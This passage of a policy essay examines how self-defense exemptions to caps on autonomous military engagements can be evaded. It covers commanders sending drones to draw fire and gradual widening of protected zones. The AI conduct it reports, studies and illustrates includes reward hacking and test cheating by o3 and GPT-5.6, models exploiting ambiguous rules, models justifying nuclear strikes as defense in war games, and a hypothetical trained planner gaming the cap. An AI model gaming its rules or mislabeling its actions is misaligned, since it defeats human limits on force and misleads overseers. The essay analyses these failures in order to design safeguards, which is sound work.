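Instead, the commander sends 12 armed drones up the valley, with orders to photograph the roads. The drones are on the list of protected assets. Three batteries fire at each drone, 36 batteries in all, and the drones and the launchers behind them fire back at every one. The software correctly records 36 defensive engagements, none of which count against the cap. At the end of the hour, the formation has destroyed the valley's air defenses and still has its full allowance of 20 attacks.

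All the batteries fired first, and the threat was immediate. But the commander had created the occasion for self-defense, as an American command could in principle do by supporting Somali soldiers as they advanced on a town. A commander who sends soldiers into fire risks their lives, which gives him a strong reason not to do it merely to get around a rule, while losing 12 drones costs only money. An enemy who understood the tactic could hold fire, but would then have to let the drones photograph the roads.

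The commander doesn't have to lie unless someone asks why the drones went up the valley. Even then, "reconnaissance" may be a true answer, because a drone can take photographs and draw fire on the same flight. Provoking an enemy in wartime is not wrong in itself. Air forces have long used decoys to make air defenses reveal themselves, and the batteries are legitimate targets. The commander's only wrongdoing is avoiding asking headquarters for the other 16 engagements.

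The commander controls the route, but the tactic works only if whoever writes the list of protected assets includes the drones. If the drones were not on the list, the 36 return strikes would count toward the cap, and the formation would have to stop after 20. There are decent reasons to include them. Armies want their drones back, and a drafter could cite the American rule on reviewing autonomous weapons, which has exempted the defense of uncrewed vehicles since 2023. A contractor may also prefer to sell a drone that can shoot back without waiting for permission.

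### Deliberate misuse and gradual drift

The exemption can grow even if nobody wants an offensive. Suppose a drone gets close to the depot every month for a year, and each time the commander responds by widening the zone's radius by 10 percent. By the end of the year, the radius has grown from 5 kilometers to almost 16, and the area has grown nearly tenfold. The commander would have had to explain himself if he had tripled the radius in one afternoon, but each of these increases was a modest response to a real danger.

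Drift of this kind is likely because missing a real attack has very different consequences for the people in charge than striking a target that posed no threat. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone evaded the defenses at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers. Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026) reports that the US Army investigated how it got through. After such an attack, everyone knows which drone the defenses missed. If the invented formation hits an enemy truck that was only delivering food, probably nobody will investigate.

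False alarms do attract attention when they lead to friendly fire. The day after the Port Shuaiba attack, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian air assault, though all six crew members survived, according to the Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026). The mistake was apparently a pilot's rather than an automated system's, since Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired on them. There is no evidence that the earlier deaths made the pilot quicker to shoot, but the two events show that a missed attacker and a mistaken shot can come a day apart in the same battle.

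Settings can also become more cautious over time. After Patriot missiles killed coalition aircrew in 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The coalition had good reason to object to those deaths, but enemy soldiers who were not attacking have nobody at headquarters to speak for them, so errors against them are unlikely to lead anyone to raise the threshold again.

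Institutional pressure can add to the drift. Hegseth's counter-drone memos of autumn 2026 make refusing a request more troublesome than approving it, and they also contain a reciprocity rule. If another service or agency has already cleared a configuration or use, ExecutiveGov reports, officials must rely on its paperwork to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. This saves months of repeated work, but if a similar rule applied to the invented formation, a loose setting that one base adopted after a bad night could spread to other bases before anyone reconsidered it.

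Existing rules on modified weapons might not cover these changes. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon if a modified version differs "substantially" from the one officials approved. No single 10 percent change would look substantial, though all twelve together might, but only if someone compared the latest setting with the original instead of the previous month's.

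Deliberate misuse would usually look different from drift. A commander who triples the zone the day before a planned advance, or adds 12 drones to the list of protected assets on the morning of their flight, probably made the change for that operation. Drift is more likely if each change follows a near miss. The hardest case to classify is a commander who inherits a wide zone, notices that it lets him hit almost anything, and leaves it alone. He hasn't changed the zone or lied, but he knows that most of his "defensive" engagements don't defend anything. If software adjusted its own threshold as it learned, there might be no human decision to examine.

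### The law of war and the option of asking

A sensible cap would exempt self-defense engagements only from the cap itself, leaving the law of war and the rules of engagement in force, as the Pentagon's exemption from senior review does. A commander who knew that two-thirds of the engagements under the loose threshold hit non-attackers, many of them civilians, could not lawfully continue just because the software classified the targets as threats.

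The law of war limits strikes on enemy forces much less. In an armed conflict, enemy soldiers and weapons are generally lawful targets whether or not they are attacking, and no rule limits how many an army may strike in an hour. The parked launcher and the 36 batteries would probably be lawful targets however the strikes were labeled. A cap restricts force that the law allows, perhaps to keep people involved in decisions or to slow a battle down. A commander can therefore obey the law of war and still defeat the purpose of the cap.

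Stricter rules of engagement could, for example, forbid strikes more than 5 kilometers from the depot or require permission to fire on anything parked. Such rules would prevent much of the misuse described here, provided they had no broad self-defense exemption of their own. A commander can stretch that exemption too, as the strike at Kunduz showed.

A commander who wants to attack can also ask headquarters to lift the cap. Directive 3000.09 has a comparable procedure, a waiver for urgent military need. If headquarters usually approved such requests within a minute, hardly anyone would bother to misuse the self-defense exemption, and a commander who could approve further engagements himself would have no reason to misuse it.

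Operators are more tempted to label a strike self-defense when asking for approval is burdensome. A request takes time, leaves a record and may be refused, and a refusal makes it much harder to go ahead under another name. American officials put almost all their strikes in Somalia under President Biden in the category that needed no advance approval. Even if most of those labels were honest, the case suggests that when one category needs permission and another does not, most of the force an army uses can end up in the second.

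Letting commanders request permission for an attack also does not prevent drift. A commander who widens the zone after every near miss believes he is defending the depot, so he would not think to ask.

### What the enemy sees

One reason to cap autonomous engagements is to keep a clash from escalating faster than people can stop it. But the enemy cannot see which engagements count toward the formation's cap. If it loses drones and batteries, it may mistake real defense for the start of an offensive. On this view, it makes little difference whether anyone misuses the exemption, because even honest defense can escalate the clash.

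This is a good objection to relying on labels to keep the peace, but an enemy can still see where the strikes land. Shooting down 60 drones on their way to the depot would not surprise the enemy. Destroying 36 batteries in the enemy's valley, or hitting a launcher while its crew slept, would look like preparation for an attack. A wider exemption moves more of the fighting into places where the enemy is likely to see it as offense.

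A false alarm could then provoke a real attack, which would justify further defense. Suppose the formation shoots down an enemy drone that was only watching the road. The enemy takes this for an attack and shells the launcher that fired. Because the shelling is a real attack, the formation's reply is real defense and does not count toward the cap. The exchange could continue for hours without the formation using any of its 20 capped engagements, even though the formation's mistake started it.

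## Could an autonomous system learn to misuse the exemption?

In the depot example, a person made every choice that moved attacks into the exempt category, but software could produce the same result without anyone choosing it. Researchers call this specification gaming: a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective or rule while defeating its purpose. The risk depends on how many decisions are left to the software.

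### Interceptors, planners and language-model agents

A fixed-rule interceptor classifies targets by criteria that people set. The Phalanx gun works roughly this way in automatic mode. Such a system can fire at the wrong object, but it can't find new ways to make an attack count as defense. If it logs an attack as defensive, the cause is an error or a setting that a person chose.

A trained planner has more freedom, because engineers don't write out its tactics. They run it through thousands of simulated battles and score the results, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. In the depot formation, a planner might determine where the drones fly, which targets they engage and when. Engineers can subtract points for exceeding the cap, but the cap then affects the planner's behavior only through its effect on the score.

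A language-model agent uses the same kind of general model as a chatbot. It would receive the cap as a written rule, judge whether a strike falls under the exemption, and write the report to headquarters. It could therefore interpret the rule too loosely or describe its actions misleadingly.

### How a planner could come to draw fire

In the earlier example of the valley with 36 air-defense batteries, the cap allows 20 engagements an hour, and return fire in defense of a drone doesn't count toward it. Suppose the planner gains one point for each battery destroyed, loses three for each engagement over the cap, and loses half a point for each drone lost. A drone that flies up the valley draws fire from up to three batteries. The enemy shoots it down, and the formation's return fire destroys the batteries.

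| Plan | Batteries destroyed | Engagements over the cap | Drones lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 20 batteries and stop | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Attack all 36 | 36 | 16 | 0 | −12 |
| Draw fire from all 36 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Attack 20 and draw fire from the other 16 | 36 | 0 | 6 | 33 |

Early in training, the planner sends drones in roughly random directions. In some runs, a drone passes three batteries, they fire, and the formation fires back. The score rises by two and a half points, so the learning algorithm makes such routes slightly more likely. In other runs, the planner attacks a twenty-first battery directly. That gains one point and loses three, so the algorithm makes such attacks less likely. After enough runs, the planner will probably settle on the last plan in the table.

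Flights near batteries led to higher scores, so this process doesn't require any intent to deceive. The planner needs no concept of defense, and it doesn't report to anyone.

A heavier penalty for exceeding the cap wouldn't help, because the best plan never incurs it. The penalty makes drawing fire attractive. Without it, attacking all 36 batteries directly would score 36 points, and the drones could stay at the depot. Since losing a drone subtracts half a point and each drone can draw fire from three batteries, the tactic improves the score once the penalty exceeds a sixth of a point per engagement. Engineers could instead increase the deduction for losing a drone. Above three points, drawing fire would no longer improve the score, but the planner would also learn to keep its drones away from much useful reconnaissance.

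A planner could also learn to wait. Suppose the formation has no drones to send forward, and an enemy drone is approaching from 8 kilometers away. Shooting it down there uses one of the 20 capped engagements, but shooting it down inside the 5-kilometer zone uses none. If waiting raises the chance of a hit on the depot by one percentage point, and a hit loses 50 points, waiting loses half a point on average. But it saves an engagement worth a full point against a battery, so the planner would take a greater risk with the depot in order to attack more.

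These invented numbers illustrate only the direction of the incentive. A planner trained against batteries that hold their fire would not learn to draw fire. Engineers might also notice the strange flights and change the scoring, but they might instead see a planner that clears the valley without violations and conclude that it works well.

Systems trained on a score have behaved like this in games. In an early case, an AI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept circling to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that this system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played. The system therefore could not have known that it was exploiting a flaw.

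### Rules with two readings

A language model may be able to tell what a rule's author meant. But an agent ordered to destroy as many batteries as possible while respecting the cap would still have a reason to read "defends a protected asset" broadly. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested how models handle this kind of conflict, using harmless rules.

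In one experiment, researchers told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with a user, who asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and generally did so even when it had 10,000. In a separate test, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one.

Another experiment used a rule that reads more like a legal clause. In a card game, a card earned 10 points if it was diamond-shaped and had a white background or had the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. The model held a black, heart-shaped card with an H. This card earns 10 points if the H is enough by itself, but 90 if a 10-point card must be diamond-shaped and also have either a white background or an H. In one transcript, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet set out both readings and claimed 90.

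A single answer like this could be an honest reading of an unclear sentence, so the researchers paired each rule with a version that swapped the two payoffs. A model that always reads the sentence the same way wins on one version and loses on the other, which averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the stronger models scored higher, so they must sometimes have changed their reading to suit the payoff. Claude did this most, though it still scored far below 100. When the rule had only one possible reading, the larger models followed it more than 90 percent of the time.

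Models derived from DeepSeek R1, which write out long chains of reasoning, generally did not exploit the loopholes. Results from a version about tax law were hard to interpret because many models inferred that the government would prefer people to pay less. The prompts also told the models to keep their objects or maximize their points, so the models were partly following instructions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what models would do without such a goal, although a military agent would also have one.

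### Cheating at tasks

Choi and colleagues gave models ambiguous rules, but METR found that OpenAI's o3 model also took shortcuts that it could recognize as unwanted. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and scoring software compared the program's output with a known correct answer. The program found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a step needed to measure the running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its shortcuts were acceptable.

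o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on another set, perhaps because o3 could see the entire scoring function there. An agent that could read exactly how software counts engagements toward a cap would be in a similar position. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists do research with real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thinks the model could probably tell that the situation was contrived.

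In June 2026, METR (2026) could not reliably measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, because the model cheated so much. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

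METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

METR did three calculations from the same model behavior, and the result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how it scored the cheating. A count of engagements would also depend on whether return fire is included. Under the planner's best plan, the formation has used 20 engagements without return fire and 36 with it.

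Agents have also acted outside their authorized scope, in tests and in their developers' own internal use.

### Whether models in war games called escalation defensive

War games played by language models are more relevant because the models choose military actions and write down their reasons. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran such games in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, with a single model controlling all eight nations in each simulation. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

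Rivera and colleagues found that the models sometimes gave deterrence or striking first as a reason for their actions. A first strike can be meant to stop an expected attack or just to gain an advantage, so these reasons were not necessarily claims of self-defense. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are also several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers, played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one scenario, the prompt gave each side a ready-made argument for anticipatory self-defense: its opponent might launch a nuclear strike within hours, failure to act first meant certain destruction, and the "window for preemptive action is closing rapidly".

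Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of this scenario. It justified this by repeating the line about the closing window almost word for word, though it also cited its opponent's behavior, including three final nuclear warnings in a row. Claude was more skeptical in its own game, noting that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and that acting on a false report could start the war it was trying to prevent. It began by returning its forces to their starting positions. GPT-5.2 also reached all-out war, but only because a rule simulating accidents replaced its choice with a more extreme one.

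Gemini therefore justified a nuclear attack as defense, but the prompt had supplied the justification. In other scenarios, models playing the aggressor often said they were seizing an opportunity. They had no reason to call their attacks defense, because the game had no rule that restricted attacks but exempted defense. Payne's results can show that a model will accept a last-window argument, but not whether it would invent one to get around a cap.

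The games also offer some evidence on whether an agent would report its own actions accurately. On each turn, the models announced a move to their opponent and then privately chose one. At low levels of escalation, Claude's moves matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. At higher levels, 60 to 70 percent of its moves were more aggressive than it had announced. However, bluffing an enemy is normal strategy, and a model that does it won't necessarily mislead its own headquarters.

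GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale where all-out nuclear war was 1,000, its median peak was 900 with a deadline and 175 without one. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much more restrained. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects, and he acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

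### How much of this applies to weapons

None of these tests involved a real weapon or an engagement cap. METR also suggests that models could treat some laboratory tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, and that a task's wording can affect how often they cheat. Weapons already in service usually have much narrower software. A Phalanx gun, for example, does not interpret written orders. There seems to be no public report of a fielded interceptor that learned to draw fire.

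General models are entering military use mainly through planning and targeting software. NDTV reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon announced AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described a network of AI agents that would give commanders better information faster while keeping human judgment at the center of targeting decisions. The military had already used Anthropic's tools in its operations against Iran. Anthropic says the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

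A planning tool could misuse a defensive category without firing anything. Suppose it proposes 40 strikes in an hour and marks 25 of them as defensive. An officer who must approve all 40 has 90 seconds for each, and the tool has already filled in the category. The gunship crew at Kunduz had much longer and still accepted the label of self-defense. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine covers part of this danger in its warning against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

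Planning software could also catch false labels. Some targeting experts hope that automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for a person to review. At Kunduz, software might have matched the building with the hospital on the military's list of protected sites, or shown that the convoy was nine kilometers away.

### Responsibility for a label that nobody chose

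Suppose the planner clears the valley, and the records list 16 of the strikes as defense. The strikes have been relabeled, but nobody lied to create a pretext. The commander asked only for the batteries to be destroyed, and the engineers never meant to reward sacrificing drones.

According to NDTV, the American military's targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tools they use. This gives someone with authority a reason to find out how the software behaves. But a commander who received planning software with an excellent test record may have had no way of knowing that it had learned to draw fire, and it would be unfair to treat him like someone who had planned the tactic.

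The engineers were in a better position to prevent it. Specification gaming is a well-known problem, and anyone who compared the four plans in the table could see which one scores highest. But several organizations may have divided the work. A contractor might set the points for destroyed batteries, one military office might set the penalty for exceeding the cap, and another might write the list of protected assets. Each choice could be reasonable, and an inquiry might find that no one was careless. The officials who approved the complete system should bear much of the responsibility, because they could have required a test of how it behaves near the cap.

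The commander's responsibility also grows with what he learns. The first time the drones fly up the valley, he may be surprised. If he reads the records, understands the pattern and sends the planner out again, he has chosen the tactic. If he then tells headquarters that the strikes were purely defensive, he is using the label as a pretext.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, and it can't excuse an unlawful attack by saying that its software classified the attack as self-defense.

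### Telling a learned label from a sensor error

After a false claim of defense, the formation's owners might blame a faulty sensor, and sometimes they would be right. But a sensor's error rate should not depend on how many engagements remain under the cap. If the software wrongly flagged 2 percent of non-attackers as attackers while it had capped engagements left, and 10 percent after it had used all 20, that would be suspicious but not conclusive. A formation is most likely to reach its cap during the heaviest fighting, when smoke or jamming can confuse its sensors.

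Investigators could distinguish between these explanations by running the same recorded sensor data through the software twice, first with the counter at zero and then at 20. If the labels change consistently with the counter, the sensors did not cause the difference. Choi and colleagues used the same principle when they swapped the payoffs and left the rule unchanged.

This test would miss a bias that training built into the threat score. Suppose that in training the system gained a point for hitting any enemy truck, lost 50 points for hitting a friendly one, and lost nothing for a false alarm. It could learn to score enemy trucks as attackers whatever the counter showed. A camera that mistakes trucks for missile launchers should do so about equally often with similar trucks on both sides. If nearly all the errors involve enemy trucks, training is a likely cause, unless the friendly trucks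 were broadcasting signals that identified them.

When drones draw fire, the self-defense label is accurate because the batteries really did shoot first, so investigators would have to explain why the planner chose the drones' routes. They could train a second planner under the same conditions, except that return fire counts toward the cap. If the second planner also sends drones up the valley, the flights probably had another use. If it keeps them at the depot, the original planner probably sent them because of the exemption.

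With a language-model agent, investigators could also read its written reasoning. o3 often described its shortcuts openly, which made many cases easy to recognize. But Choi and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not faithfully explain what a model does. Even experienced evaluators can't always classify what they find. In one task, models used software operations that the instructions had forbidden, and METR could not tell whether they were trying to get a higher score or had forgotten the instruction.

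METR also compared two ways of finding cheating in the same set of runs. Checking unusually high scores found three cases, and having another model read the transcripts found four, but both methods found only two of the same cases.

METR warns that punishing a model each time a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring instead. If a planner chooses routes that draw fire because its return fire is exempt, penalizing suspicious routes could lead it to find less suspicious ones. Changing which return fire is exempt would remove the reward for drawing fire.

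## Wording a defensive exemption that is harder to misuse

A rule can exempt self-defense by purpose, for example by not counting any strike that "defends" an asset, or by facts that outsiders can observe, such as what a weapon hit and which way the target was moving. Purpose is closer to what people mean by self-defense, since the same missile can be used to protect a city or start an invasion. But whoever fires the missile knows the purpose best and has the most reason to misstate it. Three twentieth-century arms control efforts each used one or both of these tests.

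### The search for offensive weapons in 1932

In April 1932, the Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments in Geneva adopted two British resolutions, which Hansard (1932) reprints. Governments would ban certain weapons or put them under international control, and technical commissions would pick out the weapons that were most offensive, most effective against national defense or most threatening to civilians. Since defensive weapons would stay legal, every government had a reason to call its own weapons defensive.

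The commissions' reports are in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932). The naval commission found that nearly all naval weapons were both offensive and defensive, and that separating them on technical grounds was "very difficult, if not impossible". Some delegations argued that any ship was offensive when an aggressor used it and defensive when the victim did, which would make the type of ship irrelevant.

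The answers about particular types of ship tended to follow national interest. The United States, Britain, Japan and Australia said that capital ships, the largest gun-armed warships, were not specifically offensive. Italy said they were, and 17 other delegations said it depended on size but did not agree on a limit. Japan considered aircraft carriers offensive because they were suited to surprise attacks, and nine years later it used them to attack Pearl Harbor. The United States disagreed about carriers but considered submarines offensive, which Japan disputed. China and Italy said submarines were defensive as long as fleets included capital ships but would become offensive if capital ships were abolished.

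The experts on land weapons also failed to agree. Britain wanted to class armored vehicles over 25 tons as offensive, while France set the line at about 70 tons, arguing that only tanks of that size could attack permanent fortifications. Hugh Gibson, the acting head of the American delegation, told Washington that the technical experts had failed for political reasons. In his account, France wanted no restriction on mechanized warfare, Britain wanted to protect its lighter vehicles, and the countries defeated in 1918 wanted to abolish whatever weapons the peace treaties had denied them. Gibson's own delegation also had an interest in the outcome, since it hoped to abolish tanks.

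The conference made more progress when it considered where a weapon was placed. The naval commission agreed that contact mines laid outside a coastal zone seriously endangered civilians, and several delegations called mines inside the zone defensive. Delegations still disagreed about the zone's width. France and Romania proposed the range of a modern ship's guns as the limit, which Germany thought was too far.

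Some delegations also found one type of armored vehicle they could define clearly. It had no tracks and no more than four wheels, only two of them driven, and it had to stay on roads. Anyone could check most of that by looking at the vehicle, but physical features can change. The artillery experts reported that an army could make fixed guns mobile within hours if it had the mounts ready, or within two or three months if it had to build them.

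A League of Nations committee drafted a defensive exemption in its *Report to the General Commission* (1932). It proposed banning incendiary projectiles except those designed for use against aircraft, "provided that they are used exclusively for that purpose". The committee reasoned that these projectiles worked very well against aircraft, so banning them would give aircraft a considerable advantage. It added that the exemption could lapse if the conference abolished military aircraft. The wording restricts the target, which is easier to check than the shooter's motive. An army could still have stockpiled the projectiles legally and then used them on a town.

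The conference ended without a treaty. Better wording would probably not have produced one, because governments disagreed about much larger issues than the definition of a tank, but they spent months trying to decide which weapons were offensive.

### The protective clause in the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Article I, as printed in the National Academies Press volume, bans germs and toxins in kinds and amounts with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the ban is therefore not absolute. The exemption is reasonable because a laboratory needs some anthrax to develop a vaccine against it, but the convention does not define how much is too much.

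Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the ban covered. The United States objected that no state should decide this alone. It proposed that the ban cover equipment whose design either left no use except biological warfare or showed an intention to make it usable for that purpose. The ICRC comments that little equipment would meet this test.

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, but continued a large offensive program, much of it under an organization called Biopreparat. According to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland, the program's first major defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's four main institutes and left for the West in October 1989. The convention had been in effect for more than 14 years by then. Biopreparat's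 deputy director, Ken Alibek, followed in the fall of 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program that year. The Russian government now says that it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them, while NTI writes that the Soviet program "supposedly" closed in 1992.

While the program was still running, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the program's size and scope were "not consistent with any reasonable standard" for protective or peaceful work. The agency relied on the part of the clause about quantities. Inspectors could have checked those quantities if the convention had set a numerical limit and given them access.

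Secrecy hid the program more than the word "protective" did, and the convention had no inspections. A 1969 British draft had proposed a mechanism for complaints and investigations. Under the final text, a state can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. But the wording would have mattered if inspectors had reached the laboratories, because they would have had to argue about what the germs were for, and Soviet scientists could have said they were working on vaccines.

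### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against nuclear missiles. A large early-warning radar can also help direct interceptors, and one deep inside a country could serve a nationwide defense. The treaty therefore required each country to put new early-warning radars along the edge of its territory, facing outward. However, it exempted radars for tracking objects in space, so it combined a rule that the other country could check by observation with an exemption that depended on a radar's purpose.

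In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that it had been under construction for several years. It stood about 600 miles inside the Soviet border, according to *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*. It was meant to watch the northeast, where the border was almost 3,000 miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

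Moscow said the Krasnoyarsk radar tracked objects in space. A State Department official replied that it was the wrong kind of radar for that and in the wrong place. The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* describes a secret American report which found that the radar could not track space launches and that it filled the last gap in Soviet missile warning. The Soviets let American visitors tour the site in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* adds that the radar was underpowered and easy to blind, so it may have been a clear violation without being much of a military threat.

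Soviet officials knew their explanation was weak. On 24 December 1986 one of them, Vitaly Katayev, wrote in an internal note published by the National Security Archive that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He also mentioned the "numerous explanations" Moscow had given the Americans about space. When the Foreign Ministry's arms control chief, Viktor Karpov, offered to dismantle the radar in July 1988, he still said it was for tracking "space objects", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That October Moscow transferred the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

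Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze finally called the station an "open violation" in a speech in October 1989, more than six years after the satellite found the radar and almost three years after Katayev's note (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Pride was one reason for the delay. In 1988, an ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that Krasnoyarsk had become "very much a matter of 'face'" for both governments (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*).

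The siting rule did not settle every dispute. In a November 1987 memo, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), Soviet leaders accused the United States of breaking the same article with new radars in Greenland and Britain, outside American territory. Washington called these radars modernized versions of existing ones. Both sides could see where the radars stood, so they argued over whether "modernization" was exempt.

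The United States learned about the radar from a photograph, while outsiders got their first inside account of Biopreparat from a defector. Because the radar rule relied on observable features, Washington could reject the claim that the radar was for space tracking without knowing what Soviet planners intended, although the rule did not make Moscow confess any sooner.

### An exemption for the depot

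The hypothetical formation at the supply depot is limited to 20 autonomous engagements an hour, but defensive engagements are exempt. The four ways around the cap are lowering the threat threshold, widening the protected zone, lengthening the time in which a threat counts as imminent, and sending armed drones forward to draw fire.

A narrower clause could exempt an engagement only if the target is an uncrewed object already in flight, inside a fixed zone, and on course to hit a listed asset within 30 seconds. The formation could still fire at anything else, including people and launch sites, under the usual rules, but those engagements would count toward the 20. The table lists this clause's parts along with five other safeguards.

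| Measure | Ways around the cap that it closes | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt only objects in flight toward a protected asset | Drawing fire from ground batteries; calling a parked launcher an imminent threat | An adversary, partly, from what the strikes hit |
| Exclude people and launch sites | Drawing fire; much of the gain from a lower threshold or wider zone | An adversary, partly, from what the strikes hit |
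| Fix the zone, time and list of assets in advance | Widening the zone; lengthening the time | The owning state; an adversary only if the limits are public, and then only partly |
| Give defense its own higher cap | None completely, but it limits the gain from all four | An adversary, partly, by counting its losses |
| Keep sensor logs | None alone | The owning state |
| Have someone outside the unit review the labels | Lowering the threshold; gradual changes to the zone or time | The owning state |
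| End the exemption unless someone renews it | Gradual changes to any setting | The owning state |

### Limiting the exemption to interception

Drawing fire from the 36 air-defense batteries in the valley would no longer get around the cap. The drones could shoot down incoming missiles without using the allowance if they were on the list of assets, but strikes on the batteries would count, and the formation would have to stop after 20. The trained planner in the earlier example would also lose its incentive to draw fire. With the same points, attacking 20 batteries and stopping would still score 20, but drawing fire from all 36 would score −18 instead of 30, because the planner would lose 48 points for 16 engagements over the cap and six for the drones.

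The change also makes a lower threshold less damaging. Suppose 800 of the 950 tracks an hour that are not attacking the depot are on the ground or have people aboard. That leaves 150 uncrewed objects in the air. The strict threshold wrongly flags 2 percent of these, or three an hour, and the loose one flags 10 percent, or 15. Under the old wording, they wrongly flagged 19 and 95 an hour. The loose threshold now adds about 13 mistaken engagements for each additional attacker it stops, instead of 84.

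The software still has to recognize which objects are uncrewed. In 2003 a Patriot system classified a crewed aircraft as a missile, and the new wording would have exempted that engagement. A commander could also send a drone toward enemy drones and claim the exemption for shooting down any that turned to attack it. Leaving uncrewed vehicles off the list of assets that may be defended would prevent this. The Pentagon's 2012 exemption similarly covered only the defense of installations and platforms with people on them.

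The narrower wording makes it harder to defend against a saturation attack, because the best way to stop a raid may be to destroy the launchers. If ten trucks launch the 60 drones, the formation can hit all ten and stay within its allowance, but with 40 trucks it would have to stop halfway and ask headquarters. An enemy who knew the rule could also use up the allowance by sending crewed aircraft, or send drones past the depot and turn them at the last moment, leaving less than 30 seconds to fire. The phrase "in flight" is also too narrow for defending a harbor, where the threat may be uncrewed boats full of explosives.

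### Fixing the limits and adding a second cap

Someone above the commander should set the zone, the time and the list before the formation deploys. The commander could tighten them at any moment but would need headquarters' approval to loosen them. This stops a commander from tripling the zone the day before an offensive, but it doesn't help if headquarters approves a wide zone at the start.

A single radius will not suit every weapon, because a drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour takes 100 seconds to cross a 5-kilometer zone, while a missile traveling one kilometer per second takes five seconds. A crew facing such missiles would have a good case for a larger zone. Drafters could set the zones by speed, with 30 kilometers for the fastest objects, because hardly anything harmless flies toward a depot that fast. Radar measures speed directly, so a commander could not easily classify a slow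 surveillance drone as a missile.

Any fixed zone also gives the formation a reason to hold its fire until a drone enters the zone, which could lead to deaths in a heavy raid. Headquarters could reduce this problem by counting interceptions outside the zone toward the defensive cap instead, but that would widen the exemption.

Suppose the defensive cap is 120 an hour, twice the expected raid. At one drone every ten seconds, a continuous attack would reach it after 20 minutes, compared with three minutes and twenty seconds for the original cap of 20. If the formation alerts headquarters after 60 interceptions, an officer has ten minutes to approve more. But an enemy can jam the link or send drones faster. At one per second, the cap would last two minutes. After that, someone at the depot would have to approve each shot, which would be slower than automatic fire but better than not firing.

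The second cap is there for large failures, such as a faulty software update that flags every object in the sky. It would not detect a loose threshold, which now produces about 65 exempt engagements an hour.

Setting a fixed threshold is harder because the threshold is a score that the software calculates, and an update can change what the same score means. Headquarters would do better to set a maximum rate of false labels and check whether the formation stays below it.

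### Logs and the arithmetic of an audit

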